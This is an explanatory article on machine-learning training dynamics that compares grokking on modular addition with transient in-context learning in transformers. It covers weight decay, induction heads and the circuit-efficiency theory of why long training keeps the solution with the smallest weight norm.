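# Transient in-context learning as the reverse of grokking: weight norm and circuit efficiency

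## Grokking, in-context learning and weight decay: the background

Grokking and transient in-context learning are two changes that can occur late in a neural network's training, when it already answers nearly all of its training examples correctly. A network that groks first memorises those examples and only much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps, learns to solve new cases of the same problem. In transient in-context learning, the order is reversed. The network first learns a flexible skill, solving a task from examples in its input, then loses it and relies instead on associations stored during training. Researchers have studied both changes mostly in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, using artificial tasks simple enough that they can tell which method the network is using. Much of the debate over what causes these changes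 concerns weight decay, a common training technique that pulls a network's internal numbers towards zero.

### Why a network that is always right keeps changing

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training loss, which is the network's error on the training examples. At each step, the training algorithm measures the loss on some of these examples, computes how it would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, η, scales these changes.

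Most of the experiments on grokking and transience use the cross-entropy loss. For every possible answer the network produces a score, the logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct answer gets. In the notation of Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, slightly simplified, the loss on one example with logits *z* and correct answer *y\** is

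$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_{y^*}}}{\sum_{y} e^{z_{y}}}$$

and the training loss is the average over all training examples.

This loss never quite reaches zero. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network gives the correct one a logit of 2 and the wrong one a logit of 0. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Doubling both logits doesn't change which answer the network picks, but it raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to about 0.02. Doubling them again brings the loss to about 0.0003. Training can therefore continue after the network reaches perfect accuracy, because greater confidence always lowers the loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier is trained on data it can separate perfectly, its weights grow without limit, roughly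 as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. In practice, computer arithmetic sets a limit. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traced some stalled training runs to logits so large that rounding errors corrupted the softmax.

### Weight norm and two kinds of weight decay

The easiest way to enlarge the logits is to enlarge the weights. In a plain three-layer network with no constant terms and with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, doubling every weight multiplies every logit by eight. The standard measure of the weights' size is the weight norm, ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. It can be calculated for a whole network or for a circuit, which is a part of the network that computes the answer in one identifiable way.

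Weight decay works against this growth. In one of its two common forms, L2 regularisation, the training algorithm adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

The strength of the penalty is λ. Cross-entropy pushes the weights up, the penalty pushes them down, and training settles where the two balance. If several circuits in a network all get the training examples right, this balance can differ between them, because some circuits need less weight norm than others to produce logits of a given size.

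The other form, which goes back to a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt, leaves the loss alone and shrinks every weight directly by a small fraction at each step. For plain gradient descent the two forms amount to the same thing. The penalty adds λθ to the gradient *g*, so the step from θ to θ − η(*g* + λθ) equals (1 − ηλ)θ − η*g*, which is a shrinkage followed by an ordinary step. Most transformers, however, train with an algorithm called Adam, which keeps a running record of how large each weight's gradients have been and divides that weight's steps accordingly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence then breaks down, and that for such methods no choice of penalty strength reproduces direct shrinkage. They proposed a variant, AdamW, that keeps the decay outside the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the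 two updates side by side, in a form that simplifies Adam's bookkeeping a little:

$$\text{Adam with penalty:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m + \lambda\theta}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

$$\text{AdamW:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta$$

Here *m̂* is a running average of the gradient, *v̂* is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the upper line, a weight with a history of large gradients gets little decay, while in the lower line every weight loses the same fraction.

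The same λ therefore means different things in the two lines, which affects how their experiments compare. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, each weight loses 0.1% of its size per step, and would halve in about 700 steps if nothing opposed the decay. With a penalty under Adam, λ = 0.0001 may do very little to a weight with a large loss gradient. But if a weight has almost no gradient from the loss, Adam's division scales up the tiny penalty until the weight moves towards zero at nearly the full learning rate. So λ = 0.0001 in one paper is not necessarily ten thousand times weaker than λ = 1 in another.

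The literature mixes penalties added to the loss with the decoupled weight decay of AdamW. Varma and colleagues write weight decay as a penalty in their theory but train with AdamW at λ = 1. Singh, Chan and colleagues, who established transience in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), added a penalty to the loss under Adam, and their most effective strengths were no higher than 0.0001. Small penalties can also be enough for grokking, as in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), where a two-layer network trained by gradient descent with momentum grokked with a penalty of λ = 0.0003. Momentum alone breaks the exact equivalence between a penalty and decoupled decay, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out. For large language models, the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 0.1 as a typical AdamW value.

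### Grokking and modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 gives 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the sums and tests it on the rest. A network can get every training sum right by memorizing each one separately, but it will fail the test unless it has learned some rule behind the sums.

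Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the effect on tables of this kind and named it. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all the equations for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back equations barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to match training accuracy. They ran this example without weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. Of the techniques they compared, weight decay helped most, and the network needed less than half as much data with it as with most of the others.

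The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on about 25–30% of the table and found that removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. Stronger weight decay also shortens the delay. In one-layer transformers trained for *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the delay was almost exactly inversely proportional to λ. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports the same tendency for addition on a 97-hour clock. Models generalised slowly after long memorisation at λ = 0, rapidly after a delay at λ = 1, and with hardly any memorising period at λ = 2.

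In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition on the 113-hour clock and found that its general solution used trigonometry. The network turns each number *a* into a rotation by the angle *wa*, represented by its cosine and sine, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for a whole number *k*. Its middle layers multiply the cosines and sines of the two inputs and combine the products using the school identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching one for the sine. This gives the rotation for the sum. Full turns of the circle make no difference, so wrapping around at 113 needs no extra step. The last layer then gives each candidate answer *c* a logit that follows cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest when *c* is correct. A single wave has a value of 1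 at the correct answer and 0.998 at its nearest rival, so the network adds up waves for five values of *k*, which all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Deleting any one of the five from the logits worsened performance, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

This is an unusually complete picture of what a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, still treats grokking as the best demonstration that researchers can follow a mechanism as it forms. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) found the same kind of periodic weights in a simpler two-layer network trained on squared error with no regularisation, and gave an explicit cosine formula for weights that solve the task.

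Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. Their network trained on 30% of the sums with AdamW at λ = 1, and its test accuracy approached 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). For the first 1,400 epochs it only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the trigonometric circuit formed and gradually took over from memorisation on the training sums, while the test loss stayed flat. The sudden test improvement characteristic of grokking came in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, some time after the generalising circuit had formed, when the network removed the memorising circuit, which works only on the sums seen in training. The sum of squared weights fell throughout the middle phase and dropped sharply in the last one, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay was driving the change. Their networks did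 not grok without some form of regularisation, but Gromov's did, as did the best-known run of Power and colleagues.

### Learning from the input and learning in the weights

A transformer can also come by a right answer in two ways when its input contains worked examples. In-context learning means solving a task from examples given in the input, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. (Some researchers use the first term more broadly, for any improvement in a language model's predictions as its input gets longer.)

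Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, devised a way to tell the two apart using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The network receives a row of drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then one last drawing, the query, whose label it must supply. The original rows held eight labelled drawings, as do those in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026). *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses rows of two, which are enough to show the idea. For example, the network sees a drawing of character X, the label 23, a drawing of character Y, the label 24, and then a new drawing of X.

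The network can reach the correct answer, 23, in two ways. It can find the earlier X in the row and copy the label next to it, or it can ignore the row and rely on having learned from many thousands of others that X always goes with 23. If the labels never change during training and the query's character always appears among the examples, both methods work every time, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

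Experimenters can tell in-context learning from in-weights learning only by changing the rows. To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used characters the network had never trained on and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each row, so only the row contained the answer and guessing scored 50%. To test in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the query's character out of the examples, so only stored knowledge could help and guessing scored about 1 in 1,600. Singh and colleagues added a stricter test that swaps the training labels, so that X comes with 24 and Y with 23. A network that answers 24 for X is using the row, and one that answers 23 is using its weights.

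### The induction head: match, then copy

The best-understood circuit for in-context learning is the induction head. Transformers process their input as a sequence of tokens, and their attention heads let one position in the sequence collect information from earlier positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties. When the current token is A, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier A (matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). If the sequence contains A, then B, and later A again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

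The matching step depends on a second attention head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about each token into the next one. In the example with X and Y, the label 23 then contains the information that X came before it. When the query X appears, the induction head uses this information to attend to 23 and copies it to the output. Because drawings of the same character differ, the match here has to be approximate.

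The rule works for any A and any B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so the induction head is a generalising circuit in the same sense as the trigonometric one. How much of the in-context learning in large language models it explains is less certain. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small transformers, where disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but mainly correlational evidence for large ones. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, for a minimal version of the task, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length.

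In both modular addition and the labelled-character task, two different solutions can answer every training example correctly, and a theory of training has to explain which one the network keeps after long training. For modular addition, the network can store a list of sums or use a trigonometric circuit, and a network that groks ends up with the circuit. For labelled characters, it can store a table of labels or use an induction head. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can fade as training goes on, leaving the network with the table.

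## How in-context learning fades, and how the pattern compares with grokking

The first hints that in-context learning could fade came from experiments that Chan and colleagues ran to find which properties of the training data lead a transformer to learn from its input. They varied the rows of labelled characters and trained a 12-layer network on each version for 500,000 steps.

Burstiness is the tendency of items to appear in clusters. In a bursty row, the query's character appears three times among the eight labelled drawings. A second character also appears three times, so copying the most frequent label doesn't work. In a non-bursty row, the drawings are chosen at random from the whole collection and usually don't include the query's character. The larger the share of bursty rows, the more the network learned in context and the less it stored in its weights. Raising the number of characters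 from 100 to 1,600 had a similar effect, as did flipping and rotating the drawings to make 12,800 characters. More variation among drawings of the same character also helped in-context learning, because it made the labels harder to store. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one item at a time, never beat chance on the in-context test.

Most of these networks ended up with one ability or the other, but a network could have both when some characters were much more common than others. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the item at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*ˢ, so at *s* = 0 all items are equally common, and at *s* = 1 the first appears ten times as often as the tenth. Words in natural languages follow the law with *s* close to 1. At that value, Chan and colleagues' network stored the labels of the ten most common characters and still did well on the in-context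 test.

In some runs, in-context learning rose and then declined while in-weights learning improved. This is easy to explain when the training data include non-bursty rows, because the network can't answer those from the row and eventually has to store their labels in its weights. When every row is bursty, in-context learning is enough to answer all of them, and it did not decline over 500,000 steps.

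### Training for a hundred times longer

Singh and colleagues trained on this most favourable case for up to 50 million steps. Their default network had 12 layers and a width of 64, so it represented each position in the row with 64 numbers. It trained on 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, with 32 rows per step. A typical row had three drawings of X labelled 23, three of Y labelled 24, one each of two other characters, and then a new drawing of X. Each character's label never changed, so both solutions worked on every row.

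The two tests were the same as Chan and colleagues'. Each row of the in-context test contained four drawings of each of two characters, and only the network's logits for the labels 0 and 1 counted.

In-context learning peaked after the earlier experiments had stopped, and then declined. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly over the same period. Training accuracy was perfect and training loss kept falling, so the two measures developers usually watch did not reveal the decline. The pattern was the same for two different random starts.

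Singh and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, a reason why training would move away from a solution that already works. An induction head finds its match through attention, which spreads its weight over the whole row and never puts all of it on the right label. The network can therefore never be completely confident in an answer it copies. A stored label doesn't have this limit, and cross-entropy loss always falls as confidence in the right label grows.

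### What delays the fading

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data. Depth made no consistent difference. An 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and the decline was about equally steep at every depth they tried. Wider networks peaked higher and declined more gently. To find out why, the researchers trained networks on rows that allowed only one of the two solutions. Extra width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They concluded that width doesn't strengthen in-context learning directly but probably reduces competition between the two solutions for space inside the network.

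The amount of data had two different effects, depending on what there was more of:

- **More characters** raised the peak and made the decline more gradual.
- **More drawings of each character**, up from 10 to 15 and then 20, also raised the peak, but made the decline steeper.

Two datasets each had 256,000 labelled drawings. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly on the one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than on the one with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. Singh and colleagues thought this might be because each character comes up less often when there are more of them.

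Skewed data mostly delayed the loss of in-context learning. With *s* = 1, the peak came much later and the decline after it was shallow. Stopping such a run early left a network that could both learn in context and recall stored labels. With *s* = 2, in-context learning never appeared, because a handful of characters made up most of the data and the network stored their labels instead.

To test whether the effect was specific to handwriting, the researchers replaced the drawings with token embeddings from the LLaMA 1 language models. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word or part of a word. They grouped similar embeddings into 3,200 classes of five, so that one class held "specified", "provided", "supplies", "supply" and "supplied". They built eight datasets this way from four sizes of model. In-context learning was harder to obtain than with the drawings,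 and with one random start it never emerged. Whenever it did emerge, it faded, from a lower peak and on a shorter timescale than with the drawings. This is consistent with the smaller amount of data, which was 16,000 labelled items instead of 32,000.

None of these changes to the data or the network made in-context learning permanent. Singh and colleagues suggested that natural language's very large vocabulary and Zipf-like skew may be why nobody had yet documented the fading in large language models. They warned that small models trained for unusually long could lose the ability without their developers noticing.

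### Stricter tests show the fading sooner

How soon the fading becomes visible depends on the test. In the standard in-context test, the network can only answer 0 or 1, and neither label has a stored connection with the characters in the row. Even a weak tendency to copy from the row is therefore enough for a high score. The swapped-label test is harder because X comes with Y's label, so the network has to follow the row instead of its stored answer.

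Singh and colleagues compared the tests in shorter runs, in which a separate, frozen image network had first turned the drawings into lists of numbers. With 12,800 characters, accuracy on the swapped labels rose above 50% and then clearly declined, while accuracy on the standard test did not decline. With 1,600 characters, accuracy on the swapped labels never reached 50%, and even at its best the trained network gave the stored label more often than the one in the row.

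They also tried an easier version of the in-weights test. The query's character was still missing from the row, but its correct label now appeared there, attached to the wrong character. Networks began to improve on this version earlier than on the original, evidently because they were using the row to narrow down the possible answers. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* later found that the solution left at the end of such training is mostly a hybrid of this kind, called context-constrained in-weights learning. Calling the end state a table of labels is therefore a simplification, and the original in-weights test understates how much the network has stored.

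### Other tasks and real language models

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the pattern using sequences from Markov chains instead of labelled images. Markov chains are random processes in which each state depends on the one before. The solution that did better on the training data slowly displaced the one that also worked for new chains.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found transience in three further families of tasks. In the simplest, the network receives a series of draws from an urn filled with balls of several types and has to predict the next draw. A memorising solution works out which of the training urns the draws most likely came from, while a generalising solution counts the balls of each type drawn so far, which works for any urn. Networks trained on many urns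 behaved like the counting solution, and those trained on few behaved like the memorising one. Transience occurred at intermediate numbers of urns, where networks began close to the counting solution and moved to the memorising one with more training.

There is less evidence from real language models. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined BERT models saved at different stages of training. They took sentences such as "the dog is happy", replaced the noun and the adjective with random embeddings, and trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal state to tell the noun from the adjective. Because the embeddings were random, only position in the sentence could distinguish them. Accuracy rose early in training but had dropped to chance by the end. The same thing happened in the language model Pythia-1.4B. With ordinary words, the models' use of context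 also declined, but much more slowly, and the decline was faster for common words than for rare ones.

This shows that something like transience can occur during ordinary language-model training. It doesn't show that large models lose the ability to learn a task from examples, because telling nouns from adjectives in a fixed sentence is a much narrower skill.

### Grokking in reverse

Singh and colleagues wrote that, if in-context learning counts as the more generally useful solution, its transience is "in a sense, the opposite of the grokking phenomenon", in which long training takes a network from a less general solution to a more general one. Because regularisation was known to help grokking, they reasoned that it might also prevent the fading, and in their runs a suitable L2 penalty did keep in-context learning from declining.

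| | Grokking | Transient in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Solution that comes first | Memorising circuit, right only on the training examples | In-context learning, which also works when the labels are new to the characters |
| Solution that comes last | Generalising circuit, such as the trigonometric one for modular addition | Associations stored in the weights, usually combined with a label from the row |
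| Training loss | Already very low long before test accuracy rises | Low, and still falling while in-context learning fades |
| Test that shows the change | Held-out examples of the same problem | Altered rows of a kind that never occurs in training |
| Speed of the change | Test accuracy rises late and quite abruptly, though the circuit behind it forms gradually | Gradual decline |
| Effect of more data | Shorter delay; with too little data, no generalisation | More characters: higher peak, slower decline. More drawings of each: higher peak, faster decline |

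In both transient in-context learning and grokking, two solutions fit the training data. The network learns one sooner, and the other takes over long after it has stopped making errors on the training examples. Singh and colleagues noted that having more to memorise favours the general solution in both cases. The result for extra drawings fits this pattern less well, because they also add to what the network must store, yet they made the decline in in-context learning steeper.

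### Where the comparison is weaker

"Memorising" means something different in grokking than in transient in-context learning. If a network has memorised that 100 + 50 = 37 on the 113-hour clock, that answer is correct but doesn't help with any other sum. A network that has stored the label 23 for X can answer every row in which X is the query, whatever the other characters are and whichever of the 20 drawings appears, because the label is a real regularity of the training data.

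The usual check for overfitting therefore wouldn't detect transience. If Singh and colleagues had tested their network on fresh rows made in the same way as the training rows, it would have kept getting them right throughout training. In modular addition, by contrast, grokking appears as a change in accuracy on fresh examples of the same problem.

Nearly every training row was new. Singh and colleagues estimated that their 1,600 characters allow about 1.87 × 10²⁷ different rows. At 32 rows per step, their longest run of 50 million steps used 1.6 billion rows (the paper gives 6.4 × 10⁸, which doesn't match its own multiplication). That is less than one in a billion billion of the possible rows. In contrast, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied trained on the same 3,800 or so sums at each of its 40,000 steps.

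The character task still involves a lot of repetition. With 1.6 billion rows and 1,600 characters, each character was the query about a million times. The rows were new, but they repeated the same associations, which the network stored. Chan and colleagues had already noted that networks that tend towards in-context learning can often move to in-weights learning with enough repetition.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies a related case, in which the learner must infer a linear rule from a few examples. During training, the rules come from a fixed pool, 16 in the main illustration. The best solution to the training problem is the memorising one, which treats any new set of examples as following one of the pool's rules or a weighted mixture of them. In the simplified learners analysed in the paper, error on fresh examples of the training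 tasks fell steadily as the amount of data grew, while error on unseen tasks fell and then rose again. Generalising here means doing well on tasks outside the pool, which makes the learner less accurate on tasks inside it, whereas in grokking the generalising circuit also gets the training examples right.

The meaning of "general" therefore depends on the test, unlike in addition, where 100 + 50 on the 113-hour clock has only one correct answer. When a row pairs X with 24 after training has always paired it with 23, either answer is defensible. Chan and colleagues wrote that neither kind of learning is "correct" in itself, and described their tests as measuring a bias. Turnbull and Simon add that a model given false information in its input ought to rely on what it has memorised. The choice of test also affects when, and whether, an ability seems to disappear. In the networks with 12,800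 characters, in-context learning was fading on one test while it held steady on another, and the BERT models stopped using context for meaningless words long before they stopped using it for real ones.

The last difference is speed. Singh and colleagues described the loss of in-context learning as gradual. In the 2025 *Strategy Coopetition* experiments, which used a two-layer network, in-context learning and the hybrid that replaced it were both present from about 3 million to about 20 million training rows, or roughly 100,000 to 600,000 steps, while the balance moved steadily from one to the other. Grokking looks more like a jump. Varma and colleagues attribute its sharpness to the lack of solutions between the circuits that memorise modular arithmetic and those that generalise. The character task has at least one intermediate solution, because the hybrid needs both a stored association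 and a label from the row.

Still, the contrast comes partly from how the change is measured. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, test accuracy rose to its peak between about 100,000 and nearly a million steps. That tenfold span is proportionally no shorter than the sevenfold span in the two-layer network. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the generalising circuit grows smoothly well before test accuracy responds. Both phenomena involve gradual underlying change, and they differ most in how directly the tests measure it.

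### Closer reversals of grokking

In several later experiments, networks lost a general solution in ways that resemble either the fading of in-context learning or grokking. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) studied how language models learn relations and their inverses. It found that models could apply a relation to new cases given in the input before they did well on questions that depended on memorised facts. Singh and colleagues observed the same order, which is the opposite of the usual order in grokking.

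Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, followed a rule that a small language model stored in its weights. After a sentence opening such as "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". When trained on ordinary web text, the model got 94% of the held-out test items right by step 925 but almost none by the end of its 4,400 steps. The overall loss looked normal, and the web text still contained examples of the rule. A simpler pattern had displaced the rule, because "he" is more common than "she" in the text as a whole. When the name was a boy's, so that the rule and the simpler pattern agreed, the model kept answering correctly. When trained on simple stories in which "she" follows girls' names far more often, the model kept the rule in all nine runs.

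This resembles transience, since an ability rises and falls within one run on unchanging data. But the solution that took over was wrong on the sentences in question, whereas the stored labels in the character task always give the right answer in training. Li and Sreedhar's case also shows that a rule can fade even if it doesn't depend on worked examples in the input.

The most literal reversal occurs in networks that have already grokked. Ungrokking, in which such a network goes back to memorising, requires further training on a smaller set of examples. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reported that test accuracy can also fall again on the original training set, after about 10 million steps without weight decay. Prakash (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found the same collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition and in a simpler network trained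 on images of handwritten digits. In both, test accuracy fell to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. Unlike the loss of in-context learning, this is a failure on ordinary held-out examples of the same problem, and nothing in the training data favours it.

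## The circuit-efficiency position: training keeps the solution that costs least weight

Weight decay would explain grokking if the generalising circuit could do the same job as the memorising one with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues built a testable theory on this idea. They define a circuit as more efficient if it needs less weight norm to produce logits of a given size. In modular addition, the question is whether stored sums or the trigonometric circuit can produce the same logit with less weight norm.

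An efficient circuit produces more confident predictions per unit of weight norm, so it is stronger at the point where cross-entropy and weight decay balance. A network that has memorised its training data can therefore lower its total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one. If the efficient circuit is the one that generalises, test accuracy rises.

### Three ingredients and a simulation

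In this account, grokking needs three ingredients:

1. The network can fit the training data with either of two kinds of circuit, one that generalises and one that memorises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Earlier work had proposed a similar list, with a general "inductive bias" in place of efficiency. Varma and colleagues defined efficiency in terms of weight norm, so they could measure it and make predictions from it.

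They first checked in a simulation that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking. The simulation replaces the two circuits with two fixed lookup tables, which choose among 113 possible answers. On training examples, both tables give the correct answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0. On test examples, the generalising table still gives the correct answer a 1, while the memorising table gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The network adds the two tables together after multiplying each by an adjustable strength, *w*:

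$$\text{logits} = w_G \times \text{generalising table} + w_M \times \text{memorising table}$$

Training can change only the two strengths. The network gets the test examples right when *w*_G is larger than *w*_M.

Varma and colleagues made one table slower to learn by writing each table's strength as the product of two numbers and training both. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows learning. The first number started at 0 for both tables. The second started at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising one, so the generalising table's strength initially grew about 40,000 times more slowly.

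Each table's efficiency depends on the weight norm assigned to it. A table has norm *P* at strength 1 and *w*^(1/κ)*P* at strength *w*, where κ stands for the network's depth. This scaling comes from plain ReLU networks, in which doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 2 to the power of the number of layers. The simulation used κ = 1.2 and λ = 0.005.

| Run | *P* of generalising table | *P* of memorising table | Learning speed | Result |
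|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | Generalising table slower | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4 | 2 | Generalising table slower | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speed | 1 | 2 | Same for both | Test loss falls together with training loss |

In the run with all three ingredients, the generalising table didn't grow noticeably until around step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising table, and the total weight norm fell. Varma and colleagues didn't run a version without a generalising table, in which the network could never have answered the test examples correctly.

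The simulation shows that the reasoning is consistent, but not that real networks work this way. A real network has to build its circuits during training, whereas the simulation started with its tables already built. Varma and colleagues chose many of the settings for simplicity and did not intend the model to predict numbers for real networks.

### How weight decay divides strength between circuits

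Varma and colleagues also proved a theorem about the best division of strength among any number of circuits. It assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training examples and that training can only scale each one up or down. If circuit *i* has norm *P_i* at strength 1, the total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \left(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\right)^2$$

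The circuits are interchangeable on the training data, so the training loss *L* depends only on the sum of their strengths. Moving strength from one circuit to another therefore changes only the penalty. For any given total strength, the best division is the one with the smallest penalty.

Adding a little strength to circuit *i* raises the penalty at a rate of

$$\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\,P_i^2\,w_i^{(2-\kappa)/\kappa}$$

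If κ is below 2, this rate goes up as the circuit gets stronger. The first bit of strength is cheap even for an inefficient circuit, so every circuit gets some. At the optimum, the rate must be the same for all of them, because otherwise the network could save by moving strength to the cheaper one. Setting the rates equal gives

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

If κ is 2 or more, each equal increase in a circuit's strength adds no more to the weight-decay penalty than the one before. The penalty is therefore lowest when the most efficient circuit has all the strength.

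With κ = 1.2, the exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3, so a circuit with half the norm of another gets 2³ = 8 times the strength. In the simulation's first run, where the norms were 1 and 2, the optimum is 8 to 1 in favour of the generalising table. With norms of 4 and 2, it is 8 to 1 against it. The generalising table then still has a ninth of the total strength, but the network gets every test example wrong.

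The division becomes more unequal as κ approaches 2. If one circuit's norm is 10% smaller than the other's, it gets about 1.4 times as much strength at κ = 1.2 and nearly 7 times as much at κ = 1.8.

The weight decay coefficient, λ, doesn't appear in the result because it scales the penalty on every circuit equally. A larger λ reduces the circuits' total strength but leaves each circuit's share unchanged. The argument requires some weight decay, but the exact value of λ shouldn't affect which circuit ends up stronger.

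### Why memorising gets more expensive with more data

The theorem takes the norms as given. To explain why the generalising circuit should have the smaller norm, Varma and colleagues considered what happens when the training set grows by one example.

A new training example requires extra weight only if the network gets it wrong, because its loss on that example is then high. A generalising circuit gets every new sum right, so the weight it needs should stay the same however large the training set becomes, while a memorising circuit gets nearly every new sum wrong and needs extra weight for each one.

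With few examples, memorising should take less weight than generalising. The weight needed to memorise grows with the number of examples until it equals the weight needed to generalise, at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Long training should leave the network with the generalising circuit if the dataset is well above this size, and with the memorising circuit if it is well below. Some problems may have so few possible examples that even the complete set is smaller than the critical size. The critical size shouldn't depend on λ, because λ cancels out of the division of strength between the circuits.

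λ can still affect how long the change takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) offers a theory of this delay as a complement to circuit efficiency, which concerns only which circuit ends up stronger. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), a fit to 297 runs that grokked found that doubling the share of the data used for training cut the time to grok to about a quarter, while doubling λ cut it by about a third. The same paper also gives weight decay a role in the boundary between runs that grok and runs that don't. This would contradict Varma and colleagues if every run had gone on long enough to settle. In runs of limited length, however, weak decay may simply leave a network too little time to finish the change.

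How much more weight memorising takes than generalising depends on how much a network has to store compared with the size of the rule. The amount to store is not always the same as the number of training examples. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied transformers that learned basic facts and facts that follow from them. For example, "Ana's mother is Bea" and "Bea's employer is Cole" imply who employs Ana's mother. A memorising circuit has to store every basic and inferred fact, while a generalising circuit needs to store at most two copies of the basic facts, however many inferred facts there are.

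In these experiments, grokking came sooner when the data had more inferred facts per basic fact. Increasing the total number of facts without changing that ratio did not affect the speed. This fits circuit efficiency, because extra basic facts increase the weight norm that both circuits need.

### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 input pairs, using one-layer transformers trained on the whole training set at every step.

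To measure the weight norm of each circuit separately, they needed networks that contained only one of them. For memorisation, they replaced the answers with random ones. This left no rule to find, so the network's entire weight norm went towards memorising. For generalisation, they trained on large parts of the table and kept the networks in which the trigonometric waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

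They trained many networks of both kinds with different values of λ, dataset sizes and random starts, and compared networks with similar logits. The weight norm needed to reach a given logit rose with dataset size for memorising networks but stayed flat for generalising ones. Memorising networks also varied much more in norm, and those with the lowest norms were more efficient than the generalising networks, as the theory requires for small datasets.

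Among generalising networks with the same random start and the same dataset size, a larger norm gave larger logits, as the theory predicts. The pattern did not hold across all the generalising networks together, and Varma and colleagues traced the mismatch to differences between random starts. They suspect that the random start determines which waves a network uses and that some sets of waves are more efficient than others.

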